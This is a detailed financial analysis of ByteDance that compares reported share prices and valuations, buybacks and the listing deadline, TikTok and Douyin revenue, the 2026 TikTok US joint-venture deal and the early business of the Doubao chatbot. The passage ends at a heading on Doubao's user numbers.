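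## What have buyers, and ByteDance itself, paid for its shares?

Between November 2025 and November 2026, reported prices for ByteDance shares implied valuations from about $350 billion to about $900 billion. The highest valuation in a sale reported as complete was $480 billion. The higher figures come from asking prices, unfinished negotiations and informal quotes. In the autumn of 2026, ByteDance offered to buy shares at a valuation of about $400 billion.

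Most reports give only a valuation, but those on ByteDance's buybacks also give a price per share. Dividing one by the other gives the number of shares:

$400 billion ÷ $241.35 ≈ 1.66 billion shares

The 2025 buyback gives nearly the same number, so it is possible to convert the other valuations into rough share prices.

| Date | Deal | Size | Valuation | Price per share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
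| August–September 2025 | ByteDance buys from staff | not reported | about $330 billion | $200.41 | offer |
| November 2025 | Capital Today buys from Bank of China Group Investment | about $300 million | $480 billion | about $290 | completed |
| January 2026 | HSG moves shares into a new fund | not reported | $350–370 billion | about $211–223 | fund raised by May, final price unclear |
| February 2026 | General Atlantic looks for buyers | not disclosed | $550 billion | about $332 | planned, completion unconfirmed |
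| April 2026 | A founding member looks for buyers | about $900 million | over $600 billion | over $362 | in talks |
| June 2026 | Informal quotes | unknown | about $900 billion | about $543 | rumour |
| October 2026 | ByteDance buys from staff | not reported | about $400 billion | $241.35 | offer |
| November 2026 | ByteDance buys from investors | up to $6 billion | about $400 billion | $241.35 | offer |

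### Buybacks and completed sales

ByteDance has long used buybacks as a substitute for a listing. In September 2022, after its plans to go public stalled, it offered to buy back up to $3 billion of shares from investors at just under $177 each, which valued the company at about $300 billion, according to Caixin's *ByteDance to Buy Back $3 Billion of Shares After IPO Stalls* (2022). A $5 billion buyback planned in December 2023 valued it lower, at $268 billion, according to Caproasia's *China TikTok Parent ByteDance on Track to Become First China Company* (2026).

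Since then it has climbed steadily. ByteDance offered $171 a share in 2024, then $181, and in March 2025 it offered its American employees $189.90, which valued the company at about $315 billion. Those share prices come from TechNode's *ByteDance launches new round of stock buybacks* (2025). The next staff buyback, in late summer, was at $200.41 a share.

Outside investors soon paid far more. On 19 November 2025, Bank of China Group Investment, an early ByteDance shareholder, auctioned a block of shares that it had priced at roughly $200 million, valuing ByteDance at $360 billion. Up to seven bidders took part, and Capital Today won with about $300 million, a valuation of $480 billion, according to Cao and Fan in *ByteDance’s valuation soars to US$480b in share auction*. (The valuation rose by a third, which would bring $200 million to only $267 million, so the dollar amounts are either loosely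 rounded or describe slightly different blocks.) Capital Today's founder, Kathy Xu, is the source of the claim that Zhang spends half his time on AI research, so her firm has a large investment in the company she was talking about.

This sale is the best evidence of what an outsider would pay, because the buyer and seller are both named and competitive bidding set the price. But the details come from unnamed people, the sale is a year old, and it covered only about 0.06% of the company.

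Seven weeks later, on 7 January 2026, Wu reported for Reuters that HSG, one of the investors whose valuations Bloomberg uses, was raising a *continuation fund*, a new fund that an investment firm sets up to take over holdings from its older funds. The fund would take ByteDance shares at a much lower valuation of $350 billion to $370 billion. HSG had raised $3 billion for it by May, according to Caproasia's *China $55 Billion Venture Capital & Private Equity Firm HongShan Capital Group* (2026). The fund covers several companies, and it is unclear how much of the money went on ByteDance or whether HSG kept to the January price.

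On 13 October 2026, ByteDance told staff that it would again buy back shares, paying $241.35 each before tax, the price rumoured in early September, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026). A month later it wrote to investors offering to buy up to $6 billion of shares at the same price, The Business Times reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026). People who had seen the letter described it to reporters, and ByteDance did not comment on it. The number of holders who accepted either offer is not public.

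### Asking prices and rumours

Many mentions of a $550 billion valuation for ByteDance trace back to one proposed sale. In February 2026, General Atlantic was seeking buyers for part of its stake at that valuation and hoped to complete the sale in March, according to The Standard's *ByteDance valued at 550 billion in proposed share sale by General Atlantic*. It is unclear whether the sale closed, at what price, or how many shares were involved, though later articles often describe it as complete.

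General Atlantic also used the $550 billion figure to value its holding. One of the two people who described the plan said it was sensible for the firm to expect no less from a buyer. So if the sale did not go through, the figure was only a seller's opinion of its own shares. It may still have raised Zhang's estimated fortune, because Bloomberg used General Atlantic's valuation in its June revision.

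The proposed price had a precedent. KrASIA's *General Atlantic sells ByteDance stake* mentions a private-market valuation of $500 billion in December 2025 but doesn't name a buyer or seller.

In April, one of ByteDance's founding members was trying to sell about $900 million of shares. The seller first sought a price that valued the company at $550 billion, then raised the valuation to more than $600 billion as buyers showed interest, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by DigitalToday, a Korean technology site. Several buyers were in talks, and people close to the deal thought the final price could be higher still. This is reasonable evidence of demand above $550 billion, but weaker evidence than a completed sale, because buyers can still walk away.

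The report does not name the founding member. Even if it was Zhang, the sale would have reduced his stake by only about 0.15 percentage points.

The $900 billion figure is the least reliable. Caproasia reported in June that a shareholder had proposed a block sale at that valuation, but gave no seller, buyer or size. It may have confused the valuation with the $900 million of shares on offer in April. The figure may also have come from the grey market, where private shares are traded informally through brokers and private contacts. *ByteDance reportable trades near $600B without an IPO*, from the private-share trading platform Augment, distinguished the $600 billion deals from "thinner gray-market quotes" of roughly $900 billion that week. Such a quote may be only what a seller hopes to get, and nobody has reported a sale anywhere near $900 billion.

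The evidence for a $1 trillion valuation is even weaker. ChainCatcher's *ByteDance postpones IPO plans, with off-market gray market valuation approaching $1 trillion* (2026) attributed the figure to a technology banker at Bank of America, who was describing what ByteDance might come to be worth. The same article said shares were actually trading at a valuation of just over $600 billion.

### Why the same share has several prices

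Some variation in price is normal because ByteDance's shares don't trade on an exchange, where buyers could see and take the cheapest offer. During China's crackdown on its technology companies in 2021, a Middle Eastern billionaire's family office bought shares at a valuation of $320 billion, while a hedge fund bought at $350 billion at about the same time. Osawa reports both prices in *ByteDance’s Stock Value Falls by 20% in Secondary Sale After China Crackdown*, citing one person with direct knowledge of the deals.

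The gaps in 2026 were much wider, partly because the deals were small. Capital Today needed only $300 million to set a price that newspapers then applied to the whole company, and one enthusiastic buyer is enough for a deal of that size. Someone selling $6 billion of shares would have to find many buyers, including some who think the company is worth less.

Investors also rarely get the chance to buy a large block of existing shares. One person familiar with the auction told Cao and Fan that this was probably why bidding was so aggressive. An auction raises the price further because the shares go to whoever values them most. The other bidders presumably stopped below $480 billion, so the average of all seven bidders' valuations would have been lower.

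Transfer restrictions help keep shares scarce. Private companies commonly reserve the right to approve a sale or to buy the shares first, so a seller may be unable to deliver the shares a buyer has agreed to buy. Some sellers get around this by keeping the shares in a fund and selling interests in the fund. The buyer then owns a claim on the shares rather than the shares themselves, and should pay less for it. Special protections an early investor negotiated may not pass to a new owner.

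Fees can also distort the reported price. If a buyer pays a price that values ByteDance at $600 billion, plus a 5% broker's fee, the reported valuation could be either $600 billion or $630 billion. Funds that buy private shares may also charge yearly fees and take part of any profit, which a headline valuation would not include.

Some buyers also know more about ByteDance than others. The company does not have to publish accounts, so many buyers rely on leaks, sellers' documents or older figures. General Atlantic's chief executive, Bill Ford, sits on ByteDance's board and presumably sees much more, which could make a careful buyer wonder why the firm wants to sell. General Atlantic's innocent explanation is that some of its funds are near the end of their lives and must return money to their investors. This is plausible, because it first invested in 2017 and private equity funds typically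 last 10 to 12 years.

The biggest price differences probably come from who sets the price. In the November 2025 auction, seven bidders competed. General Atlantic proposed its own valuation. HSG managed both the funds giving up the shares and the fund receiving them. A low price would help the new fund's investors at the expense of the old funds' investors, and would make the new fund's later profits look better. In the buybacks, ByteDance alone chose the price.

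### Why did ByteDance offer only $400 billion?

The autumn price was about 17% below Capital Today's and at least a third below the price under discussion in April. ByteDance and the April seller set their prices in different ways, so the gap doesn't mean that ByteDance lost a third of its value between April and November. The autumn price was 20% higher than ByteDance's own offer a year earlier.

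钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, an essay by an outside contributor, argues that ByteDance chose a low price to keep shareholders' expectations in check. The company's profit fell slightly in the first half of 2026 because it spent heavily on AI. On this view, the $400 billion valuation reflects what managers think they can deliver in the next few years, while valuations of $550 billion and above reflect scarcity and buyers' fear of missing out.

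The essay is probably right about scarcity, but its argument partly conflicts with its own account of the board. It reports that in May 2026 the directors decided against an early listing because the valuation would "only get higher". If the directors believed that, $400 billion was probably not their honest estimate of the company's worth, especially since other investors were already discussing $600 billion.

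A less flattering explanation is that ByteDance wanted to buy cheaply. When a company buys shares for less than they are worth, the holders who sell lose and those who keep their shares gain. At $241.35 a share, $6 billion buys about 25 million shares, or 1.5% of the company. If ByteDance is worth $550 billion, those shares are worth about $8.25 billion, so the remaining holders gain $2.25 billion. If Zhang sold nothing, his part of that gain would be nearly $500 million, and his stake would rise from 21% to about 21.3%.

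This gives ByteDance a reason to offer a low price, but it does not show that ByteDance planned to do so. Investors can refuse, and those able to sell elsewhere at a $550 billion valuation presumably would. ByteDance could also end up buying very few shares if its price is low.

Staff have fewer choices, and the October offer to them may matter more than the November offer to investors. ByteDance limits how much staff can sell. They can sell half of each batch of options that came with a job offer once it vests (becomes theirs), and another 10 percentage points each year after that. They can sell all of their vested performance awards from before 2026, but only 55% of later ones at first, and another 15 points each year after that. They can sell half of their bonus options after one year and all of them after two.

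The limits suggest that ByteDance expected many staff to accept $241.35, because it would have had little reason to cap sales if almost nobody wanted to sell. Some staff may have needed the money, though, so the limits don't show that the price was fair. ByteDance said the buyback was voluntary and meant to provide cash for such staff.

The staff offer may also explain the investors' price. ByteDance would have had trouble telling employees in October that their shares were worth $241.35 and then paying investors $332 in November, so it had good reason to reuse the staff price, which was apparently circulating by early September. The November price may therefore reflect a decision about pay made in the summer and have little bearing on what ByteDance was worth in November.

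A cautious price for staff has advantages. If ByteDance followed the secondary market up to $600 billion and the market then fell, it would have to tell employees that their shares had lost value. Something similar happened when the valuation in its buybacks fell from $300 billion in 2022 to $268 billion in late 2023. A low price also makes each staff buyback cheaper, because the limits apply to the number of shares. For the investor buyback, ByteDance capped the total at $6 billion, so a higher price would have bought it fewer shares rather than raised its spending.

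The most likely explanation seems to be that ByteDance set a cautious price for staff and reused it for investors. This fits the timing and does not require the directors to doubt their own optimism. ByteDance may also have welcomed the chance to buy shares cheaply. The number of shares that investors sell would be a useful test. If they rush to sell the full $6 billion, few of them can sell at a $550 billion valuation elsewhere. If most refuse, the buyback price is weak evidence of the company's value.

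### The listing deadline

In the November letter, ByteDance also asked investors to extend a deadline by four years, to 11 December 2030. By that deadline, it must either list its shares or give outside shareholders the right to sell their entire stakes back to it. *Στα 400 δισ. δολάρια η αποτίμηση της ByteDance* (Ζαφειροπούλου, 2026) described the same choice between a listing and a buyout.

A four-year extension to that date implies that the existing deadline is 11 December 2026, four weeks after the letter became public. By early December it was not publicly known whether investors had agreed. The timing suggests that the buyback was partly meant to win their agreement, since it offered some cash to investors whom ByteDance was asking to wait. But the amount was small. Institutional investors own about 58% of ByteDance, a stake worth $232 billion at the buyback valuation, and $6 billion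 would cover less than 3% of that.

ByteDance could not easily buy out all these investors at that price. Doing so would cost more than four and a half times its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion, and at a $550 billion valuation it would cost $319 billion. Buying out only a quarter of them would still cost $58 billion at the lower valuation, and ByteDance must also pay for its AI programme.

How much pressure this puts on ByteDance depends on the price in the contract, which the reports do not give. Redemption clauses in Chinese start-up deals often entitle investors to their original money plus interest, not the current value of their shares. If ByteDance's clause does the same, early investors would have no reason to use it. General Atlantic first bought in at a valuation of about $20 billion. At 8% interest a year, its money would have roughly doubled since 2017, while ByteDance's valuation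 has risen twentyfold even at the buyback price. The right would then protect investors against a collapse in the company's value, and they would lose little by extending it.

If the clause promises a market price instead, the deadline gives investors leverage, because they could threaten to ask for their money unless ByteDance lists or offers better terms. The two sides would also have to agree on the market price. ByteDance could cite its own buyback price of $241.35, while investors could cite $332 or more. That would give ByteDance another reason to keep its buyback price low, though there is no evidence that it considered this.

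ByteDance has said very little in public about listing. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in March 2025 that the company had no plans to list. In 2026, chief executive Liang Rubo told staff at an all-hands meeting that a listing was "not on the table at this time", according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Augment. Neither report rules out a listing in a few years.

ChainCatcher relayed foreign media reports that the board agreed in early May 2026 to postpone a listing. Zhang reportedly thought the valuation could still grow, and that listing now would give too much of the benefit to late investors who had taken no risk. Those investors would buy at the listing price and profit from any later rise, which existing shareholders would rather keep. According to Hu, ByteDance does not urgently need the money either, and it might start by listing some of its smaller businesses.

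If Zhang expects the valuation to grow, he has little reason to want a deadline in 2026. An extension would let him wait, and the yearly buybacks let impatient shareholders sell a few of their shares.

### What each price means for Zhang's fortune

The table shows what Zhang's 21% stake would be worth at each valuation, with and without the 10% discount that Bloomberg applies. The last column compares these values with Gautam Adani's $104.8 billion fortune when Zhang overtook him on 16 September.

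| Valuation | Where it comes from | Stake, no discount | Stake, 10% discount | Compared with Adani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | November 2026 buyback | $84.0 billion | $75.6 billion | below either way |
| $480 billion | Capital Today's purchase | $100.8 billion | $90.7 billion | below either way |
| $550 billion | General Atlantic's asking price | $115.5 billion | $104.0 billion | above only without the discount |
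| $600 billion | April 2026 talks | $126.0 billion | $113.4 billion | above either way |
| $900 billion | June 2026 rumour | $189.0 billion | $170.1 billion | above either way |

Zhang passes Adani at a valuation of about $499 billion ($301 a share) without the discount, or about $554.5 billion ($335 a share) with it. The confirmed sale and ByteDance's own offers were all below $301 a share, so Zhang's first place in September depended on valuations higher than any buyer is publicly confirmed to have paid. The fund managers behind Bloomberg's estimate may know of other sales, and a price from November 2025 could well have been too low by September.

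At a $550 billion valuation, the ranking depends only on the discount applied to Zhang's stake. The share deals offer little help in choosing that discount, because no buyer has yet had to price a comparable stake. Zhang's is more than 300 times as large as the one Capital Today bought.

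## What do TikTok and Douyin earn, and what did the US deal change?

ByteDance made a net profit of about $42 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $200 billion. Most of the revenue came from Douyin in China, but overseas revenue, nearly all of it from TikTok, grew more than twice as fast. Under the US deal of January 2026, ByteDance gave up control of American users' data and what the app shows them, but kept the American advertising and shopping businesses.

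### Revenue and profit since 2024

ByteDance does not publish full accounts. Most figures for its results come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and the company did not comment on the latest ones.

| Period | Revenue | Growth | Net profit | Profit margin | Share of revenue from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 billion | 29% | $33 billion | 21% | 25% |
| 2025 | about $200 billion | 29% | $42 billion | 21% | about 30% |
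| First half of 2026 | about $120 billion | about 30% | about $20 billion | 16.7% | over 30% |

The 2024 amounts come from *ByteDance*, a profile by Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies. The Information got the 2026 figures from three people with knowledge of the results and published them in *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. The 2025 totals appear in 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, the fullest Chinese account of that report.

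Sacra's own estimate of 2025 revenue is lower, at $186 billion, or 20% growth. The higher figure fits better with the growth Chinese media reported, which was nearly 50% abroad and about 20% in China, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*. If a quarter of 2024 revenue came from abroad, those rates would put the 2025 total at about $197 billion.

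ByteDance's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $28 billion higher than a year earlier, but its profit fell by a single-digit percentage, so costs must have risen by at least that much. The Information attributed the increase mainly to AI. ByteDance's margin was 26% in 2023, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

### Three figures for the 2025 profit

The widely quoted figure of $50 billion for ByteDance's 2025 profit began as a forecast. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) reported on 19 December that, according to its sources, the company had earned about $40 billion in the first three quarters and was on course for roughly $50 billion for the year. By June 2026, Outlook Business and others were describing the $50 billion as profit already earned.

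The $42 billion figure was reported in September 2026 and covers the whole year. A bad fourth quarter could reconcile the two figures, but profit would have had to fall sharply, to about $2 billion from an average of $13 billion in each of the previous three quarters. ByteDance did spend heavily on AI chips and computing in the second half, a person familiar with the matter told Yang for *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*.

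The first-half figures make that explanation harder to believe. If $20 billion was a single-digit percentage fall, ByteDance earned at most about $22 billion in the first half of 2025. To reach $40 billion after nine months, it would have needed at least $18 billion in the third quarter, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Bloomberg's sources seem more likely to have used a measure that gives a higher profit, perhaps by leaving out the cost of staff shares. Neither report defines its measure, so this is a guess.

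Several Chinese outlets implied a much lower figure in April 2026, when they reported that net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025. Yicai's *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* measured the fall from $33 billion, which would leave less than $10 billion.

Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, said in a public post that the fall came mainly from changes in the cost of preferred stock and options and did not reflect actual operations, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026). Without those items, Li said, both revenue and profit had grown.

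Preferred shares often come with a right to sell them back to the company, like the one ByteDance must give its investors if it misses its listing deadline. International accounting rules can treat such shares as debt. When the company's valuation rises, so does the debt, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid nobody. For example, if preferred shares make up 40% of a company whose valuation rises by $50 billion, the company would record a $20 billion loss.

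Li had reason to play down the fall, but the explanation fits a 27% rise in profit, to $42 billion. Li also conceded that the operating margin had shrunk in the second half of 2025, as Douyin's shopping business slowed and newer businesses cost more.

So $42 billion is probably the best figure for what the business earned in 2025. Bloomberg's June estimate of Zhang's wealth implied a valuation of $491 billion, nearly 12 times that profit. Using the $50 billion figure would lower the multiple to about ten and make ByteDance look cheaper.

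### Where the revenue comes from

About $140 billion of the 2025 revenue came from China and $60 billion from abroad. In the first half of 2026, overseas revenue was more than $36 billion.

ByteDance doesn't break down its revenue by type of business, and outsiders have only rough estimates. 25号观察's *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, names three main sources of revenue in China, which are advertising, online shopping and local services such as restaurant deals. It infers that ByteDance's Chinese advertising revenue grew by 10% to 20% in 2025, after allowing for sales growth of nearly 30% in shopping and 50% in local services. The estimate is loose because ByteDance's income from those sales may not have grown at the same rate as the sales themselves.

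According to the same commentary, revenue in the first half of 2026 grew by under 20% in China and perhaps more than 40% abroad. Those rates are a little too low to produce the reported total growth of 30%. If the 70% of revenue from China grew by 20% and the other 30% grew by 40%, total revenue would have grown by 26%. Overseas growth was probably above 50%, unless growth in China slowed less than the commentary suggests.

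The part of the overseas business run from Britain is the best documented, because companies there must file accounts. TikTok's British entity, which also manages continental Europe and Latin America, had revenue of $9.1 billion in 2025, up 45.7%. It made a profit from those regions for the first time, according to a Forbes report cited in 蓝洞新消费's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026). Its revenue in 2022 was $2.6 billion.

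For the United States there are only estimates. 钛媒体 puts TikTok's American advertising revenue at $11.8 billion in 2025 and $13.4 billion in 2026. (It gives the growth rate as 27.9%, but those two amounts imply 13.6%.)

Together, the British entity and American advertising account for about $21 billion, roughly a third of overseas revenue. The other $39 billion would have to come from Asia and the Middle East, American shopping commissions, other apps such as the video editor CapCut, and live-stream gifts. That remainder is so large that the American estimate may be too low.

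Live-stream gifts are a separate source of income in China and abroad. Viewers buy virtual coins and spend them on gifts for streamers, and the platform keeps part of the money. There is no reliable public figure for how much ByteDance earns this way.

### How ByteDance earns money from a sale

ByteDance can earn both a commission and advertising revenue from the same purchase. Creators show products in videos or live streams and send viewers to a storefront inside the app. The platform takes a commission on what they buy (Gordon, 2026, *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*). Sellers also pay for advertising so that more people see those videos.

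Suppose a viewer buys a $40 face cream through a TikTok video, and the platform charges the seller a 6% commission, or $2.40. If the seller also spent an average of $4 on advertising to win each sale, ByteDance's revenue is $6.40. The seller uses the rest to pay the creator and to make and ship the cream.

The $40 is the *gross merchandise value* (GMV), the total price of the goods sold through a platform. Companies often include orders that customers later cancel or return. GMV helps measure how popular a shopping service is, but most of the money belongs to the sellers.

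Douyin's shopping GMV, the total value of goods sold through the app, reached 4.4 trillion yuan in 2025, according to 36氪's *抖音电商上半年GMV增速近20%，继续放缓但优于大盘*. That is more than $600 billion, three times ByteDance's total revenue.

ByteDance's advertising revenue is hard to separate from its shopping revenue because much of the advertising is for goods sold on its own apps. Over the past year, Douyin moved Juliang Qianchuan, the tool sellers use to buy these ads, from its advertising department to its shopping division. A seller's spending on these ads could count as either advertising or shopping revenue, depending on how ByteDance does its internal accounts.

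Growth in Douyin's shopping business is also slowing. 36氪 reported that GMV grew by 46% in 2024, nearly 30% in 2025 and just under 20% in the first half of 2026. A Douyin representative called the latest information inaccurate but gave no other figure. 25号观察 put the growth at about 15%.

During the "618" shopping festival in June, Douyin's sales grew by about 19%, short of the 24% to 25% it had hoped for. It paid for part of that growth with more generous coupons, raising the discount on a 2,000 yuan order from 200 yuan to 300.

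Douyin has also struggled to get people to visit specifically to shop. Its marketplace officially accounts for 40% to 50% of GMV, but many of those orders begin with a video or live stream that sends the viewer there. Former employees told 36氪 that purchases from people's own searches made up only about 10% of the total by the third quarter of 2025.

### How big is TikTok Shop?

TikTok Shop, which operates outside China, is much smaller than Douyin's e-commerce business but growing much faster. Its GMV was $50.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up 92% from a year earlier, according to Momentum Works' *TikTok Shop on track to surpass US$100 billion GMV globally in 2026*. The United States became its largest market, with $11.8 billion, up 103%.

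Momentum Works, a research firm in Singapore, estimated 2025 gross merchandise value (GMV) at $64.3 billion, with $45.6 billion from Southeast Asia and $15.1 billion from the United States, TechNode Global reported. The Chinese outlet Jiemian put GMV for the same year close to $100 billion, with 400 million active buyers, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance’s global e-commerce push lifts revenue as AI costs mount*.

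That is a gap of about a third. If Jiemian is right, TikTok Shop had nearly reached $100 billion one year earlier than Momentum Works expected. Estimates of its 2025 growth also differ, from nearly 70% in the Chinese reports to 94% according to Momentum Works. By either estimate, TikTok Shop grew far faster than ByteDance as a whole.

The American figures are more consistent. In *TikTok Shop’s growth points to a bigger role*, EMARKETER forecasts US sales of $23.4 billion for 2026. That now looks cautious, because it would leave only $11.6 billion for the second half, which includes Christmas. TikTok Shop took about 2% of American online retail spending in July, up from 1.2% a year earlier.

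American customers are using TikTok Shop more like an ordinary online shop. Its marketplace section accounted for 51.4% of US sales in the first half of 2026, up from 36%, while live streams fell from 14% to 8.2%, according to Lin, in *TikTok fought to stay in the US*. Momentum Works attributes this to shoppers who still discover products in videos but increasingly search and compare before buying. The figures may overstate the change, because many of Douyin's marketplace sales were really video sales completed on a different page.

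Even at a generous 10% commission, $50.3 billion of sales would bring in about $5 billion, less than a seventh of ByteDance's overseas revenue in the same six months. The increase in sales over the year would have added about $2.4 billion in commission at that rate, while overseas revenue rose by at least $8 billion.

Chinese reports attribute most of ByteDance's overseas growth to shopping. They could be right if they count ads bought by TikTok Shop sellers as part of shopping. Otherwise, ordinary advertising probably contributed more. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) credits both shopping and advertising.

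### What ByteDance sold in the United States

In a deal that closed on 22 January 2026, ByteDance sold about 80% of TikTok USDS Joint Venture, a company that manages American users' data, the recommendation algorithm and content moderation. This is narrower than the sale of TikTok's US business that news reports often describe.

BGR's *TikTok Sale Details Emerge, As Company Signs Agreement* gives the main stakes:

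| Owner | Share of the joint venture |
|---|---|
| Oracle, an American software and cloud company | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Others | about 5% |

ByteDance is the largest single shareholder in TikTok's US business, but its stake is just below the 20% limit in the 2024 law. The other shareholders include affiliates of two existing ByteDance investors, Susquehanna and General Atlantic, according to LexisNexis, so each firm has an interest in both companies.

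The joint venture stores American users' data on Oracle's servers, reviews the app's source code and decides what content to allow. It also retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data. Six of its seven directors are American, and ByteDance controls the seventh seat.

Other American companies, which ByteDance still owns outright, handle advertising, shopping and marketing. The joint venture's announcement, published by Silver Lake, confirms this division. ByteDance also still owns the underlying algorithm. Selling it outright would have required Beijing's approval, a problem ByteDance avoided by keeping it.

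Much of this resembles Project Texas, ByteDance's 2023 proposal to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials inspect its code. American politicians rejected it and passed the law instead. The main difference this time is that outside investors own most of the company doing the work.

### How much of the US profit does ByteDance still get?

The contracts between the joint venture and ByteDance are not public, so the exact profit split is unknown. The most detailed description is from September 2025, when the parties were still negotiating the terms. NDTV's *ByteDance To Get 50% Profit From US TikTok Under Trump Deal* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that ByteDance would receive about half of the US profit or more.

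Under that proposal, the American business would first pay ByteDance a fee for using the algorithm, possibly 20% of the revenue it generated. On revenue of $20 billion, the fee could reach $4 billion. ByteDance would then receive about 20% of the remaining profit, in line with its stake.

For example, if the business made $8 billion before paying the fee, ByteDance would receive $4 billion as the fee and $0.8 billion as its share of the remaining $4 billion. Its total of $4.8 billion would be 60% of the profit. The percentage would be higher if the business were less profitable, because the fee depends on revenue.

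It isn't clear how this proposal fits the final structure. If advertising and shopping belong entirely to ByteDance, their revenue reaches ByteDance first, and ByteDance may then pay the joint venture for its services. People briefed on the talks told the Financial Times that ByteDance would get roughly half of the profit and would also receive other US income, according to China Economic Review's *ByteDance set for outsized share of US profits under TikTok deal*.

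The first-half results suggest that ByteDance still counts most American revenue as its own. The overseas share of its revenue was higher after the January deal than before it, which would have been very difficult if the total no longer included one of TikTok's most valuable markets. These figures cover revenue rather than profit, however, and ByteDance may now be passing on some of what it earns in the US.

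### What did the deal cost ByteDance?

US vice-president JD Vance valued the new American company at about $14 billion, while analysts had expected $35 billion to $40 billion for TikTok's US business. Ashwin Binwani of Alpha Binwani Capital said the deal could be the most undervalued technology acquisition of the decade.

The comparison is misleading, though, because the $14 billion covers only the joint venture, according to the Financial Times' sources, while the analysts were valuing the whole US business. At $14 billion, 80.1% of the joint venture is worth about $11 billion. It is not public how much of that went to ByteDance and how much stayed in the new company to fund it.

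If ByteDance gave up half of the US profit, that would be the largest cost. Half of a business worth $35 billion to $40 billion is $17.5 billion to $20 billion, before subtracting anything the buyers paid. The loss would be at most 4% of a valuation of around $500 billion.

ByteDance also has less control over the app. Its advertising and shopping businesses depend on keeping people watching, but the joint venture now trains the software that chooses the videos. If the joint venture made the recommendations worse or removed content that users liked, ByteDance would lose sales and could not overrule it.

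The new investors are paying the US government a fee of about $10 billion for its part in arranging the deal. They had paid $2.5 billion by March, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TheWrap's *Trump Administration Poised to Pocket $10 Billion Fee for Brokering TikTok Deal*. ByteDance may have borne some of the fee indirectly, because investors who expect to pay it will offer less to the seller.

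The deal still faces some legal risk. In March 2026, small investors in two rival social media companies sued President Trump and the attorney general to overturn its approval, according to Observatorio Global. Reuters's *ByteDance to Retain Control of TikTok US Operations* (September 2025) had reported that members of Congress might question whether ByteDance had sold enough to satisfy the law.

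### Did ending the threat of a ban raise the valuation?

Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research, credited the deal with a "re-rating" of ByteDance, meaning that investors had become willing to pay more for the same earnings. While a ban was possible, investors had to allow for the loss of the American business, a forced sale at a bad price, and perhaps similar action by other governments. The deal removed much of that uncertainty, so investors could value the rest of the company on its results.

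The direct loss from a ban would have been fairly small. Analysts valued the US business at $35 billion to $40 billion, about a tenth of ByteDance's $365 billion valuation in March 2025. If the deal raised ByteDance's valuation by much more than that, the threat of a ban must also have lowered investors' valuation of the rest of the company.

One way to test this is to compare Bloomberg's valuations with ByteDance's results. The table uses results from the latest full year for the first two valuation dates and from the 12 months to June 2026 for the third.

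| Date | Valuation | Revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue | Valuation ÷ profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $365 billion | $155 billion | 2.4 | 11 |
| June 2026 | $491 billion (implied) | $200 billion | 2.5 | 12 |
| September 2026 | $558 billion (implied) | about $228 billion | 2.4 | about 14 |

Between March 2025 and June 2026, ByteDance's valuation rose by 35%, while revenue rose by 29% and profit by 27%, so growth in revenue and profit can explain most of the increase. If investors had kept paying the same multiple of revenue or profit, the company would have been worth $464 billion to $471 billion in June. The remaining $20 billion to $27 billion or so reflects investors paying a higher multiple, and is less than the value of the US business itself.

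This comparison doesn't prove the deal had little effect. President Trump had already postponed the ban by March 2025, so investors may have become less worried before the comparison begins. The multiple might have fallen if there had been no deal. On the other hand, some of the $20 billion to $27 billion could reflect enthusiasm for ByteDance's AI products.

The timing of share sales doesn't show how much the US deal affected ByteDance's valuation either. Capital Today bought shares at a valuation of $480 billion in November 2025, a month before TikTok signed the agreement, but the outline of the deal had been public since September. The price may already have reflected a lower US risk, or Capital Today may never have been very worried about that risk.

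Between June and September, the valuation rose by another 14% even though profit had begun to fall. The investors whose valuations Bloomberg used in June already knew about the US deal, which had closed in January, so the deal is a less convincing explanation for this increase. Revenue growth would explain almost all of it if investors expected profits to follow.

Ke's other claim, that ByteDance still looked cheap, has more support. In the first half of 2026, Meta had slightly lower revenue than ByteDance, at $117 billion, and the same growth rate. Meta's market value was about $1.7 trillion, while Caplight, which tracks private share deals, valued ByteDance at $630 billion. Investors were paying nearly three times as much for each dollar of Meta's sales as for each dollar of ByteDance's, and they could sell Meta shares on any trading day.

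## How large is the Doubao chatbot as a business?

Doubao is by far the most popular AI app in China, with 419 million monthly users in September 2026, but it brings in very little money. In May 2026, the Chinese business outlet LatePost estimated that it earned less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day and cost at least tens of millions to run. ByteDance has since introduced subscriptions and added more shopping to the app, but the revenue from these is not yet known.

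### What Doubao does

ByteDance released Doubao in August 2023. By May 2024, it had more monthly users on Apple devices than Baidu's Ernie chatbot, which had entered the market first, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Fortune (2024).

Users of the free version can ask questions, search the web and discuss pictures, web pages and documents without limit. They can also make a limited number of images, videos, slides and spreadsheets, according to 杨's *豆包专业版开启灰度测试，高级版年费5088元* (2026). A chemistry teacher interviewed for 钛媒体's *豆包收费背后* (2026) used Doubao to prepare slides, mark homework and draft messages to calm parents.

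### How many people use it?

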